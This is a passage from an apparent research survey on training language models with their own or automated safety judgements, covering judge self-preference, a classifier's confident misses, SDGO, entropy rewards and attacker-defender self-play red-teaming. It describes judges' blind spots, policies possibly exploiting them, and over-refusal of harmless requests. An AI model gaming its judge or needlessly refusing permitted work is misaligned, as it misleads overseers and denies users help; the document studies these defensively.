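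Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used more reliable reference answers, because a program could check whether each response met a criterion. Even then, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the response was their own than when an unrelated model had written it. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error on its own responses, although 97% of its verdicts overall were right. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. On medical conversations, however, where the reference was a vote among models, several judges were harder on their own responses than on others'.

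These studies measured medical quality, instruction following and code. Only a few have looked at verdicts about harm, and their evidence is weaker:

- Keeman and Keeman found that the Gemini judge scored messages from its own family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. But it scored all messages about 0.7 points higher, so much of the gap is general leniency. The Claude judge scored its own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the others did, which Keeman and Keeman take to mean that it showed no favouritism. Yet it was about 0.6 points stricter overall, so its strictness may hide a preference. The judges may also simply differ less about messages with few faults.
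- In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), two small models used as judges labelled nearly all responses to harmful requests from their own families as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 classed as answers. People had labelled responses to only ten requests as a check.
- *ADVERSA* (2026) compared how models judged their own and one another's safety responses, but had only 15 conversations and left the question open.

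The best evidence on safety concerns a related effect. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as writing code or forwarding an email. A model tended to rate the same action as safer when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn than in a user's message in a new conversation. In one setting, this made the model five times as likely to approve an insecure code change. Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, usually less than half a point out of ten. Judging each response in a new conversation, as Yuan and colleagues do with their separate marking prompt, therefore avoids most of the problem.

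Tests on other models' work can overstate how well a judge rates its own. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code that another model had written, it scored 0.99 at separating working code from failing code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When models generated code and rated it in the same turn, the score was 0.89. Developers should therefore test a judge on responses from the model it will judge, using the same prompt format as in training.

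All four responses to a request come from the same model, so self-preference that raises all four scores equally cannot change which one wins. But self-preference does harm if developers use a fixed cut-off for safety, or if the judge is especially lenient towards its worst responses. Khullar and colleagues found such uneven leniency in code, where ratings rose more for incorrect solutions than for correct ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured themselves more when they were wrong, and that longer reasoning before the verdict helped. But Khullar and colleagues found no consistent improvement from more reasoning, and Pombal and colleagues found none on instruction following.

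### Confident mistakes

Developers can save money by using a cheap judge for most responses and sending only uncertain cases to a stronger one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied what this arrangement misses. Its main judge, a commercial product called Jev, gives the probability *p* that a response is harmful. Jev's confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, and responses with a confidence below 0.93 go to the stronger judge. A response with *p* = 0.30 has a confidence of 0.70, so it gets a second check. A response with *p* = 0.04 has a confidence of 0.96, so it passes without one, even if it is harmful.

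On a test set with 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of them, or 11.2%, and made no confident false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the confident misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses would then go to the stronger judge. Adding Llama Guard 3 would not have reliably caught Jev's misses, because it also confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, compared with about three if their errors were independent.

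The researchers propose checking a judge in four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's questions and choose the lowest threshold at which its confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on labelled examples.
2. Still before training, count its confident misses and false alarms on other labelled responses, and check whether added sentences change its verdicts. For Jev, they changed at most 1.7% of the "harmful" verdicts and none of the confident ones.
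3. During training, have two other judges score the policy's responses without affecting its reward. Use their verdicts to track how much harm the training judge confidently passes, as a share of all responses to harmful requests. A clear fall is a pass, and a clear rise means that the developers need another judge or a different form of reward. Unclear results go to human reviewers.
4. Near the end of training, have people label a sample that includes responses the judge confidently passed.

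After an update to the judge, developers repeat the second and third stages and check that the old threshold still works. A new judge has to go through all four stages. When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, judging all 4,324 test items again cost $0.14. The two versions agreed on at least 98.2% of items in every dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses. In a self-rewarding loop the judge changes every round, so developers would need to repeat at least the update checks each time. The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on this study, so those still need testing elsewhere.

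In the third stage, the choice of what to count can change the conclusion. In the main training run with Llama 3.1 8B, harmful responses to harmful requests fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, according to one of the outside judges. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed also fell, from 1.48% to 0.54%. But their share of the remaining harm rose from 14% to 18%, because training reduced the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. The rising share alone would suggest that the policy was learning to exploit Jev's mistakes, even though the amount of missed harm had fallen.

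The researchers also tested the trained models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal on borderline requests. The last column shows how often a language model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on ordinary instructions. Each pair of figures comes from two training runs.

| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench attack success | Borderline requests refused | Wins against original |
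|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | 28.7% | |
| Reward from Jev's probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Reward from a yes/no verdict | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |

Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless requests gave the best HarmBench results and made the model more useful than the original, but in one run the model refused many more borderline requests. In two runs with Qwen2.5 7B, this reward lowered attack success from 24.0% to 2.7% and 11.7%, while refusals of borderline requests rose from 17.9% to 70.2% and 26.6%, respectively.

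The yes/no reward lowered attack success on HarmBench, but confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Developers who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the reward. Jev was separate from the model being trained, so these results do not show how well a model would do if trained on its own verdicts.

### When people disagree

All these tests depend on human labels being right, but people often disagree about borderline harm. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from late in training, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.21). Of the 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but one of the outside judges flagged, 13.3% were harmful according to the final label. The figure rises to 33.3% if a "harmful" label from either person counts.

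In the whole sample, Jev confidently passed ten responses whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o mini, the stronger judge in the study, flagged none of them, and the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged one. The judges seem to share a mistake, but they may have been right about some of these responses, since the two human labellers never both labelled one harmful. Ten disputed cases are too few to tell.

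Judges can agree with people much more closely than they did in the Jev study. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge reached a kappa of 0.86 with human labels on whether responses gave operationally useful harmful content. The narrow question may have helped, but the two studies also used different responses. A judge that agrees well with people on one set of material may not do so on another. Alloula and colleagues found that their best judge in Korean ranked seventh in Japanese.

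It helps to have at least two people label each test response and to keep each person's label, so that developers can count misses on clear cases separately from disputed ones. Misses on clear cases are a reason to correct the judge, while disputes may mean that the policy needs a more precise rule.

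## Training a model on its own safety judgements

Language models are often better at recognising harm than at avoiding it, which lets them learn from their own verdicts. *SDGO* tested seven language models on 500 harmful requests from a public set called AdvBench, reworded and hidden inside harmless-looking tasks. Each model got the requests twice, once to answer and once to label as harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5-72B labelled 100% of them harmful but resisted only 21% when it had to answer. Almost all the models had a large gap between the two rates.

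The 100% score may overstate how well Qwen recognises harm. Every request in the test was harmful, so a model that labelled all disguised text harmful would get the same score. A fairer test would include harmless requests in the same disguises.

A model's answer also appears to follow its verdict when the verdict comes first. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. When they overwrote the decision with "refuse" on 104 harmful requests, even models without extra safety training replied safely every time. Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization (SDGO) is meant to produce the same effect through training, so that the model doesn't have to write a verdict before each answer.

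### How SDGO turns verdicts into rewards

Each of SDGO's three rounds uses 2,000 new training examples. These include harmful and harmless requests, both with and without disguises from four attack methods. Without the disguised harmless requests, the model could learn to refuse anything in an unusual format.

The current model responds to each request eight times, with settings that make the responses vary. Because these responses are new, training addresses the model's current mistakes. The same model then reads the request with each response and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is appropriate. Its instructions define an appropriate response as one that gives real help with a harmless request or clearly refuses a harmful one.

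The first two answers set the basic reward. It is 1 for a safe response to a harmful request and −1 for a harmful one. If the model labels the request safe, the reward is 0.5 for a safe response and −0.5 for a harmful one. When the response is safe but inappropriate, the reward changes sign. The full scheme is therefore:

| Model's label for the request | Safe, appropriate response | Safe, inappropriate response | Harmful response |
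|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sign change is meant to prevent over-refusal. A needless refusal contains nothing harmful, but it scores −0.5 if the model correctly classifies the request as harmless.

GRPO then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The updated model answers requests and judges the responses in the next round. The rewards use no human labels or outside models, although the researchers chose the mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

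### One update, worked through

GRPO converts the eight rewards for a request into advantages, which determine how strongly training pushes each response up or down. For a response with reward *s*, the advantage is

$$A=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the average reward in the group and *σ* is its standard deviation.

Suppose the model recognises a request as harmful, refuses it properly in two of its eight responses and gives harmful help in the other six. If it labels all eight correctly, the rewards are 1 for the two refusals and −1 for the rest. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each refusal has an advantage of about +1.73 and each harmful response about −0.58. Training makes the refusals more likely and the harmful responses less likely. Each refusal counts for more than each harmful response because refusals are rarer.

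As in any GRPO training, the model learns nothing from eight answers that all get the same reward, whether their labels are right or wrong. Eight harmful answers, for example, have no effect if the model labels them all harmful or all safe.

Misjudging the harmful request as harmless can be damaging. Suppose the model does this and gives the six harmful answers 0.5 each. Its instructions penalise needless refusals, so it gives the two refusals −0.5 each. The advantages are the same size as before but have opposite signs, with −1.73 for the refusals and +0.58 for the harmful answers. The rule against over-refusal then leads to the model being trained not to refuse a harmful request.

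The difference between the table's two rows often disappears because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Rewards of 1 and −1 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The scale matters only when the model labels the same request differently alongside different responses, which can happen with a borderline request because the model judges it afresh each time. For example, it might label the request harmful alongside four refusals and harmless alongside four helpful answers, and judge each response proper. The refusals get 1 and the answers 0.5, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. On such requests, the reward favours refusal even though the model found all eight responses acceptable.

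### Results and how far to trust them

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both models on responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. The first test set had 120 AdvBench requests in each of the four disguises used in training, 480 in all. The second had 300 requests and was meant to be less familiar. The last column covers 250 XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a Python process.

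| Model | Attack success, first set | Attack success, second set | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 34% | 28% | 6% |
| Trained on Claude's responses | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Trained with SDGO | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 81% | 51% | 2% |
| Trained on Claude's responses | 6% | 6% | 17% |
| Trained with SDGO | 0% | 3% | 6% |

SDGO did better than Claude's responses in every comparison, and its side effects were modest. Each model refused about ten more of the 250 harmless requests than before. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, tested with 100 questions each, changed by at most three points. Putting examples of refusals in Llama's prompt also reduced attack success on the first set to 0%, but it lowered the model's mathematics score from 88% to 33%.

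Most of the improvement seems to have come from the verdicts about harm. The researchers measured how often a model's label for a request disagreed with its behaviour, in either direction. Training reduced this rate on the first test set from 36% to 0% for Llama and from 68% to 1% for Qwen. In a separate comparison, they attributed almost all of the reduction to the harm-based part of the reward (over 65 points for Qwen and 35 for Llama).

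These results are strong, but the test was narrow. The zeros come from 120 underlying requests, and every disguise in the first set had also appeared in training. Two-thirds of the second set put new requests inside disguises from training. Only 100 requests used unfamiliar attacks, and the original Llama already resisted nearly all of those, with attack success of 6% for one attack and 0% for the other. Qwen provides better evidence on the unfamiliar attacks. Attack success against Qwen fell from 32% to 4% for the first and from 20% to 0% for the second, with 50 requests each.

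GPT-4o decided which responses were harmful, and the researchers did not compare its verdicts with human labels. They counted refusals of harmless requests by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "It's important to", though the second can easily appear in a helpful answer. They tested only two small models. The gap between labels and behaviour shrank in each of the three rounds, but these results don't show what would happen with more rounds.

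Ma and colleagues later tested SDGO on a harder problem, attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages so that each message looks innocent. They found almost no benefit. All the methods in their comparison used the same training conversations. SDGO raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 47.9% for Qwen3-8B. The margin of error is nearly two points, so the Llama result is indistinguishable from no change. DPO raised Llama's score to 69.4%, and fine-tuning on safe conversations raised it to 75.9%.

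The Qwen3 result deserves less weight. Ma and colleagues had to adjust the settings of four other methods before those methods improved Qwen3 at all, and SDGO might also have done better with adjusted settings. On Llama, the published settings worked for the other methods, so poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for SDGO's result there. More likely, the model did not recognise harm when it was spread over a conversation, so training on its own verdicts taught it little. The safe-response rates alone cannot confirm this. Ma and colleagues do show that success against single disguised requests does not guarantee success against other attacks.

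### Rewarding confidence instead of a verdict

A model's own judgement of safety doesn't have to be a written verdict. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, rewarded a model for giving responses in which it was confident. Their method is called SIRL, for Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning. At each step of a response, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. For a response of *T* tokens, the average entropy is

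$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at step *t*. The reward is −*H̄*, so training favours the response with the lowest entropy. The model writes four responses to each request, and GRPO compares them as before.

The reward does not refer to harm, but it works because the refusals of a safety-trained model tend to have low entropy. Across 1,000 attempted attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy was 0.477 for safe responses and 1.161 for harmful ones, and three other models showed the same pattern. Shen and colleagues explain that safety training repeatedly reinforces a small number of standard refusals, so the rest of a refusal is predictable once the model starts it. A harmful answer could continue in many more ways.

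Entropy would be a poor way to judge single responses. If it followed a bell curve for both harmful and safe responses, the reported effect sizes imply that a random harmful response would have higher entropy than a random safe one about 76% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, and 66% for Llama 3.2 3B. Training can tolerate this much noise because it averages over thousands of comparisons, provided the errors don't consistently favour the same harmful answers.

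Shen and colleagues trained their models on about 15,000 unlabelled requests and tested them on 100 harmful requests, each combined with 20 attack methods. The share of attacks resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.8% to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Attacks that adapted to the trained model were harder to resist. The two Llama models resisted every attempt by one that searches randomly for a successful prompt, but the two Qwen models resisted only 71% to 89%.

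In the control runs, random rewards left Llama 3.1 8B's resistance almost unchanged at 85.2%, while reversing the reward to favour high entropy reduced it to 72.1%. Low entropy therefore carried useful information about safety in this model, and the gain was not a side effect of further training.

But SIRL depends on what the starting model does confidently. If a model had learned to give fluent, predictable instructions for making a weapon, the reward would reinforce that behaviour. Shen and colleagues assume that the starting model has already had safety training, as all four of their models had. SDGO also needs a starting model that can recognise harm, but unlike SIRL, it has a judge whose instructions developers can change.

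Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related reward, which favours whichever answer a model gives most often. They trained five small models on mathematics problems mixed with adversarial requests from three sources. Attack success fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and source, stayed at 1% in one, and rose from 82% to 94% in the other. The researchers conclude that this reward amplifies a model's existing behaviour, whether safe or harmful. Yet attack success on one model fell from 74% to 0%, so the reward does not always reinforce the most common behaviour. They attribute this to how answers end: refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers all end differently. The reward compared only the endings, so the most common ending could come from refusals even when most answers were harmful.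 On this account, a model must already refuse in a standard way for the reward to make it safer, but it need not refuse very often.

Rewarding standard refusals also rewards needless ones, because a needless refusal is just as predictable as a justified one. As SIRL training continued, scores in a mathematics competition first rose and then fell, because the models occasionally refused harmless questions. Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps for this reason. Their main results include no test of over-refusal like XSTest, so it is uncertain how often the models refused harmless questions at that point.

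Stopping early may be unavoidable with this kind of reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, mainly in mathematics. With every such method they tried, performance rose and later fell. They argue that these rewards only strengthen the preferences a model starts with, which helps where the model is more confident in correct answers and fails badly where it isn't. This result applies more directly to SIRL than to SDGO, because He and colleagues did not study general self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues. They also tested self-verification on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it, and preliminary results showed steady improvement without the later collapse.

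### When recognition and behaviour agree

SDGO closes the gap between the harm a model can recognise and the harm it avoids producing, so the training signal weakens as the method succeeds. Suppose every response has the same chance of being harmful and the model labels all of them correctly. At Qwen's original attack success rate of 81%, about 81% of groups of eight would contain both safe and harmful responses. At 3%, only 22% would, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1%. Groups that were all safe or all harmful would produce no update. Harder requests could make mixed groups more common again, as long as the model can still recognise the harm.

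The remaining failures would increasingly be cases in which the model does not recognise the harm. In those cases the reward either gives no signal or, as in the example with the signs reversed, is wrong. Recognition can still improve indirectly because the judge and the policy share weights, and the figures in *SDGO* imply that it did. This may be partly because the judge had long instructions in training to break complicated requests into parts and look for harm in each, while the recognition test used a prompt of a few lines. The detailed instructions may have helped the model find harm it would otherwise have missed, and training could then have enabled it to recognise such harm without them.

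Research on other tasks also suggests that the gains run out quickly. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) assumes that improvement comes from the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check solutions. In its mathematical model, this gap approaches its limit exponentially, so most of the gain comes early. The prediction fitted data from a small language model on mathematics problems. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that without new information, improvement usually stops after two or three rounds, regardless of the model's capacity. SDGO's three rounds fit this pattern, but attack success on its first test set had reached zero by the third, so that test could not have shown further progress.

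Continuing past that point could also do harm. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers trained a model on its own majority answers to questions with known solutions. Performance rose briefly and then fell sharply. When they excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests the wrong answers were the main cause of the collapse. To do the same for safety, a developer would need independent labels to find the wrong verdicts.

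Rewards based on a judge's probabilities, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, can extend the training signal a little. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, however small. If seven responses score 0.97 and one scores 0.96, the last gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the seven had scored 1 and the last −1. When the judge finds all eight responses about equally safe, this division can turn random variation in its scores into large advantages.

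Information from outside the model can improve it more than its own judgements can. Tan and colleagues rewarded a small model when its verdicts on its own text matched a judge's, and after about 100 steps those verdicts agreed with a strong outside judge about 89% of the time. The SDGO researchers also used outside labels, fine-tuning their trained Qwen model on 2,520 harmful requests that Claude had labelled. These examples taught the model only to label requests, yet attack success on the second test set fell from 3% to 0%. The same examples lowered the original Qwen's rate from 51% to 46%. The researchers take this as evidence that SDGO had linked recognition to behaviour. The evidence is weak because 3% of the test set is only about eight or nine requests. All the labelled requests were also harmful, so the model may have just learned to say "harmful" more often.

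Ma and colleagues used outside information in a simpler way. They built each training conversation from a request they already knew to be harmful or harmless. The model wrote a decision before every reply and was rewarded when it matched the known answer. The average share of safe responses reached 90.4% for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen3, on the same test where SDGO had barely helped. Asking for a decision had already raised the two scores to 66.3% and 71.8% before any training. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

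## Generating harder test requests in each round

A model eventually stops learning from a fixed set of requests. Once it handles them all safely, every response to a given request gets the same reward, leaving no difference to learn from. As with SDGO, the training signal weakens well before that point, because the model gives both safe and harmful responses to fewer and fewer requests.

A fixed set of requests can also stop being useful for training while the model is still unsafe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that a model trained on a fixed set soon became almost perfectly safe on that set, but the improvement carried over poorly to other requests. After such training, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still gave harmful responses to 51.4% of the adversarial requests in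 WildJailbreak, a public benchmark, down from 74.2%. A possible remedy is to train a model to write requests that the current policy gets wrong.

### Training an attacker

Red teaming is the search for requests that make a model misbehave. In the automated version, an attacker model rewrites a plain harmful request, the defender (the policy) responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker gets a higher reward when the response is harmful, and the defender when it is safe. Once the defender resists one kind of request, the attacker is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another.

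Generating harder requests only works if the defender keeps learning. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When the defender was also learning, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. With the fixed defender, the judge also marked about 40% of the attacker's rewrites as having turned a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse.

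MART (Multi-Round Automatic Red-Teaming, 2023) was an early method of this kind and used separate models for the attacker and the target. Researchers can train two such models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. More recent self-play systems use the same weights for both roles, with different instructions for each, so every update affects both.

### Self-play with one set of weights

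In Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues developed, an attacker rewrites requests and a defender responds to them. The judge is WildGuard, a safety classifier that labels whether the request is harmful and whether the response is harmful or a refusal. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it gets the defender to refuse one of those. Without them, the defender could win every game by refusing everything. The attacker loses reward if its rewrite turns a harmless request into a harmful one, or the reverse.

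The researchers support the design with a theorem. Let *y<sub>A</sub>* be the attacker's request, *y<sub>D</sub>* the defender's response, and *r* the judge's score, which runs from −1 to 1. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

Here *π<sub>A</sub>* and *π<sub>D</sub>* are the attacker's and defender's strategies. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, and suppose a plain refusal always scores 0. The defender's average score is then at least 0, because it could always refuse. If any request led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by sending only that request, so at equilibrium no request leads to a response that scores below 0.

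Real training only approximates an equilibrium, and the actual rewards include other terms. A more serious limitation is that "safe" in the theorem means a score of at least 0 from the judge, so a harmful response still counts as safe if the judge gives it a positive score.

The results below are for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The last two rows show runs that add ordinary training on the original model's own answers to preserve its general quality. The final column is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

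| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | HarmBench attack success | Harmless XSTest requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2% | 13.1% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 8.3% | 96.8% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Fixed requests, with ordinary answers | 50.5% | 8.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary answers | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

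Self-play was clearly safer than fixed requests on both benchmarks. The two methods hardly differed on the harmless XSTest requests, but self-play caused slightly more needless refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are written to look like attacks. The original model answered 99.2% of those, compared with 98.3% after training on fixed requests and 95.5% after self-play. With the ordinary answers added, the rates were 98.8% for fixed requests and 96.9% for self-play. Both methods badly damaged general quality unless the researchers added the ordinary answers, but adding them removed some of self-play's safety gain. Self-play alone took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed requests. The improvement was also smaller against attacks spread over several messages, whose success rate fell from 76% to 66%.

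Liu and colleagues checked whether the gains were specific to the training judge. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, slightly lower than the 48.9% for the version trained with WildGuard, so the model had evidently learned more than how to satisfy one classifier.

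### Replaying past failures

An attacker that moves on to new requests leaves old ones behind, and the defender may forget how to handle them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, addressed this in a system called Safety Self-Play. One model again plays both roles, starting from 5,000 harmful goals. An external language model, working from written usage rules, scores each response from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The rewards for a score *S* are

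$$r_{\text{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}$$

The attacker's and defender's rewards for an exchange always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. For example, a response that scores 4 earns the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

The system stores the failures of both roles. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, it keeps the goal for another attempt. If the defender's reward is below 0.5, it keeps the attacking request. It chooses which stored items to replay by giving each a priority:

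$$(1-\bar r)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here *r̄* is the item's latest reward, *n* is the number of times the system has replayed it, *N* is the number of items in the pool, and *c* is √2. The first term favours worse failures, and the second favours items the system has rarely replayed. In a pool of 80 items, about the size each pool reached, a partial failure (*r̄* = 0.25) that has never been replayed has a priority of 3.71, while a complete failure (*r̄* = 0) that has been replayed three times has a priority of 2.48. The formula therefore mostly spreads replays across the pool. The system removes an item once its reward reaches 0.5.

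A response that scores 3 gives the defender exactly 0.5, so under this cut-off the system treats the request as solved, although the researchers count a score of 3 as a successful attack in their evaluation.

Wang and colleagues tested four models against six attack methods. The table gives the average attack success over the six. ACE-Safety (2025) is another method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

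| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 81.3% | 68.4% | 74.9% |
| MART | 12.9% | 15.6% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| ACE-Safety | 3.5% | 6.9% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Safety Self-Play | 2.0% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The gap to MART is large, but the gap to ACE-Safety is at most a few points. For one attack on Vicuna, the researchers report 5.1% in one place and 10.1% in another, and the higher figure would raise the Vicuna average to 6.5%. The evaluation used the same kind of 1-to-5 scoring as the reward, so it is less independent than the checks on Self-RedTeam.

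The average for Qwen rose from 2.0% to 5.1% without replay, to 6.2% with two separate models for the roles, and to 4.2% with random choice instead of the priority formula. On Mistral, the formula made little difference, and random choice did slightly better against three of the six attacks.

Safety Self-Play doesn't train on harmless requests, so nothing in its reward discourages needless refusals. The trained models refused 24% to 25% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, fewer than with the four other defences compared. But Wang and colleagues give no refusal rate for the original models, so it is unclear how many of these refusals the training caused. Training did lower Qwen's scores on tests of general ability, from 91.6% to 87.2% in school mathematics and from 79.5% to 72.6% in general knowledge.

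The researchers trained for three iterations but did not report attack success after each one. The two roles' rewards swung back and forth around 0.5 without replay, but both tended to rise with it. With replay, newer failures also replaced most of the early ones in the defender's pool. This is some evidence of lasting progress, though all of it comes from the training judge.

### Keeping the attacks varied

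An attacker can also settle on a few requests that work and keep rewording them. *DACE* (Diversity-Driven Adversarial Co-Evolution; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success. It trained separate attacker and defender models in turn, 15 steps at a time, for ten rounds. The attacker labels each request with one of 12 kinds of harm and one of 10 styles, giving a grid of 120 cells. An archive of successful attacks records how many fall into each cell.

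The diversity reward depends on how much a new attack would even out the archive. The researchers measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when all cells are equally full. They divide the increase in entropy by the largest increase any single attack could bring, which keeps the reward useful late in training, when one more attack barely changes a large archive. A decrease in entropy earns 0. Suppose a grid had only four cells, holding 7, 2, 1 and 0 attacks. A new attack would earn 1 in the empty cell, 0.46 in the cell holding 1, 0.25 in the cell holding 2, and 0 in the cell holding 7. The attacker gets half the reward if the attack fails.

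Half of DACE's starting requests are harmless. As in Self-RedTeam, the defender loses reward when it refuses a harmless request, and the attacker gains when it does. The defender also trains on old attacks, 32 in every batch of 96. The system estimates how dangerous each archived attack still is from its past successes and failures, and reduces the weight of old results by 10% each round. It therefore occasionally retries attacks that stopped working several rounds ago.

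The diversity reward and replay fix different problems. Without the diversity reward, the archive covered 34.7% of the grid at the end of training, compared with all of it for the full system. Removing replay barely reduced coverage, but the defender lost some of its resistance to earlier attacks. Attacks archived around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time against that run's final defender, compared with 7.3% in the full system. Each figure comes from a single run.

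Yu and colleagues also compared DACE with MAGIC (2026), an earlier system with separate models but no diversity reward or replay. Late in training, DACE's attacks covered 88.3% of the grid and MAGIC's covered 45.8%, but the variety of their wording differed much less. Wang and colleagues concluded that self-play alone produces varied attacks, but they measured only wording, and attacks that are worded differently can still use the same strategy.

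DACE has the best evidence on whether requests get harder from round to round. Against four models that played no part in its training, its attacker succeeded 63.5% of the time at step 150 and 67.7% at step 300, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. The success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 43.9% to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues also tested attackers from different rounds against defenders from different rounds. Later attackers succeeded more often against any given defender, and later defenders resisted any given attacker better. Attacks succeeded 1.6% to 3.4% of the time when attacker and defender came from the same round, and at most 1.9% of the time when the defender came from a later round. Those rates appear to come from the training judge and are probably too low, but the trend suggests that both sides kept improving.

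### How much the result depends on the judge

DACE used Qwen3Guard both as its training judge and to score the main safety results. Yu and colleagues then scored the same models with two judges that were not used in training. The table shows attack success on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
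| MAGIC | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

DACE made the model much safer according to all three judges, but their scores differ on how much harm remains and how far DACE is ahead of MAGIC. Its lead is 13 points according to Qwen3Guard, 21 according to WildGuard and half a point according to GPT-4o. DACE did better in most of the other comparisons, but on this benchmark the GPT-4o result is close to a tie. The model answered 90.4% of harmless XSTest requests both before and after training, according to GPT-4o, so the safety gain did not come from refusing more of them.

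The researchers say that the very low rates are an artefact of scoring the result with the training judge, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. When they trained DACE with WildGuard and scored it with Qwen3Guard, attack success was 7.4%, almost as low as before. Qwen3Guard also flagged fewer of the original model's responses than WildGuard did, so it may be more lenient on this material. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge is most accurate.

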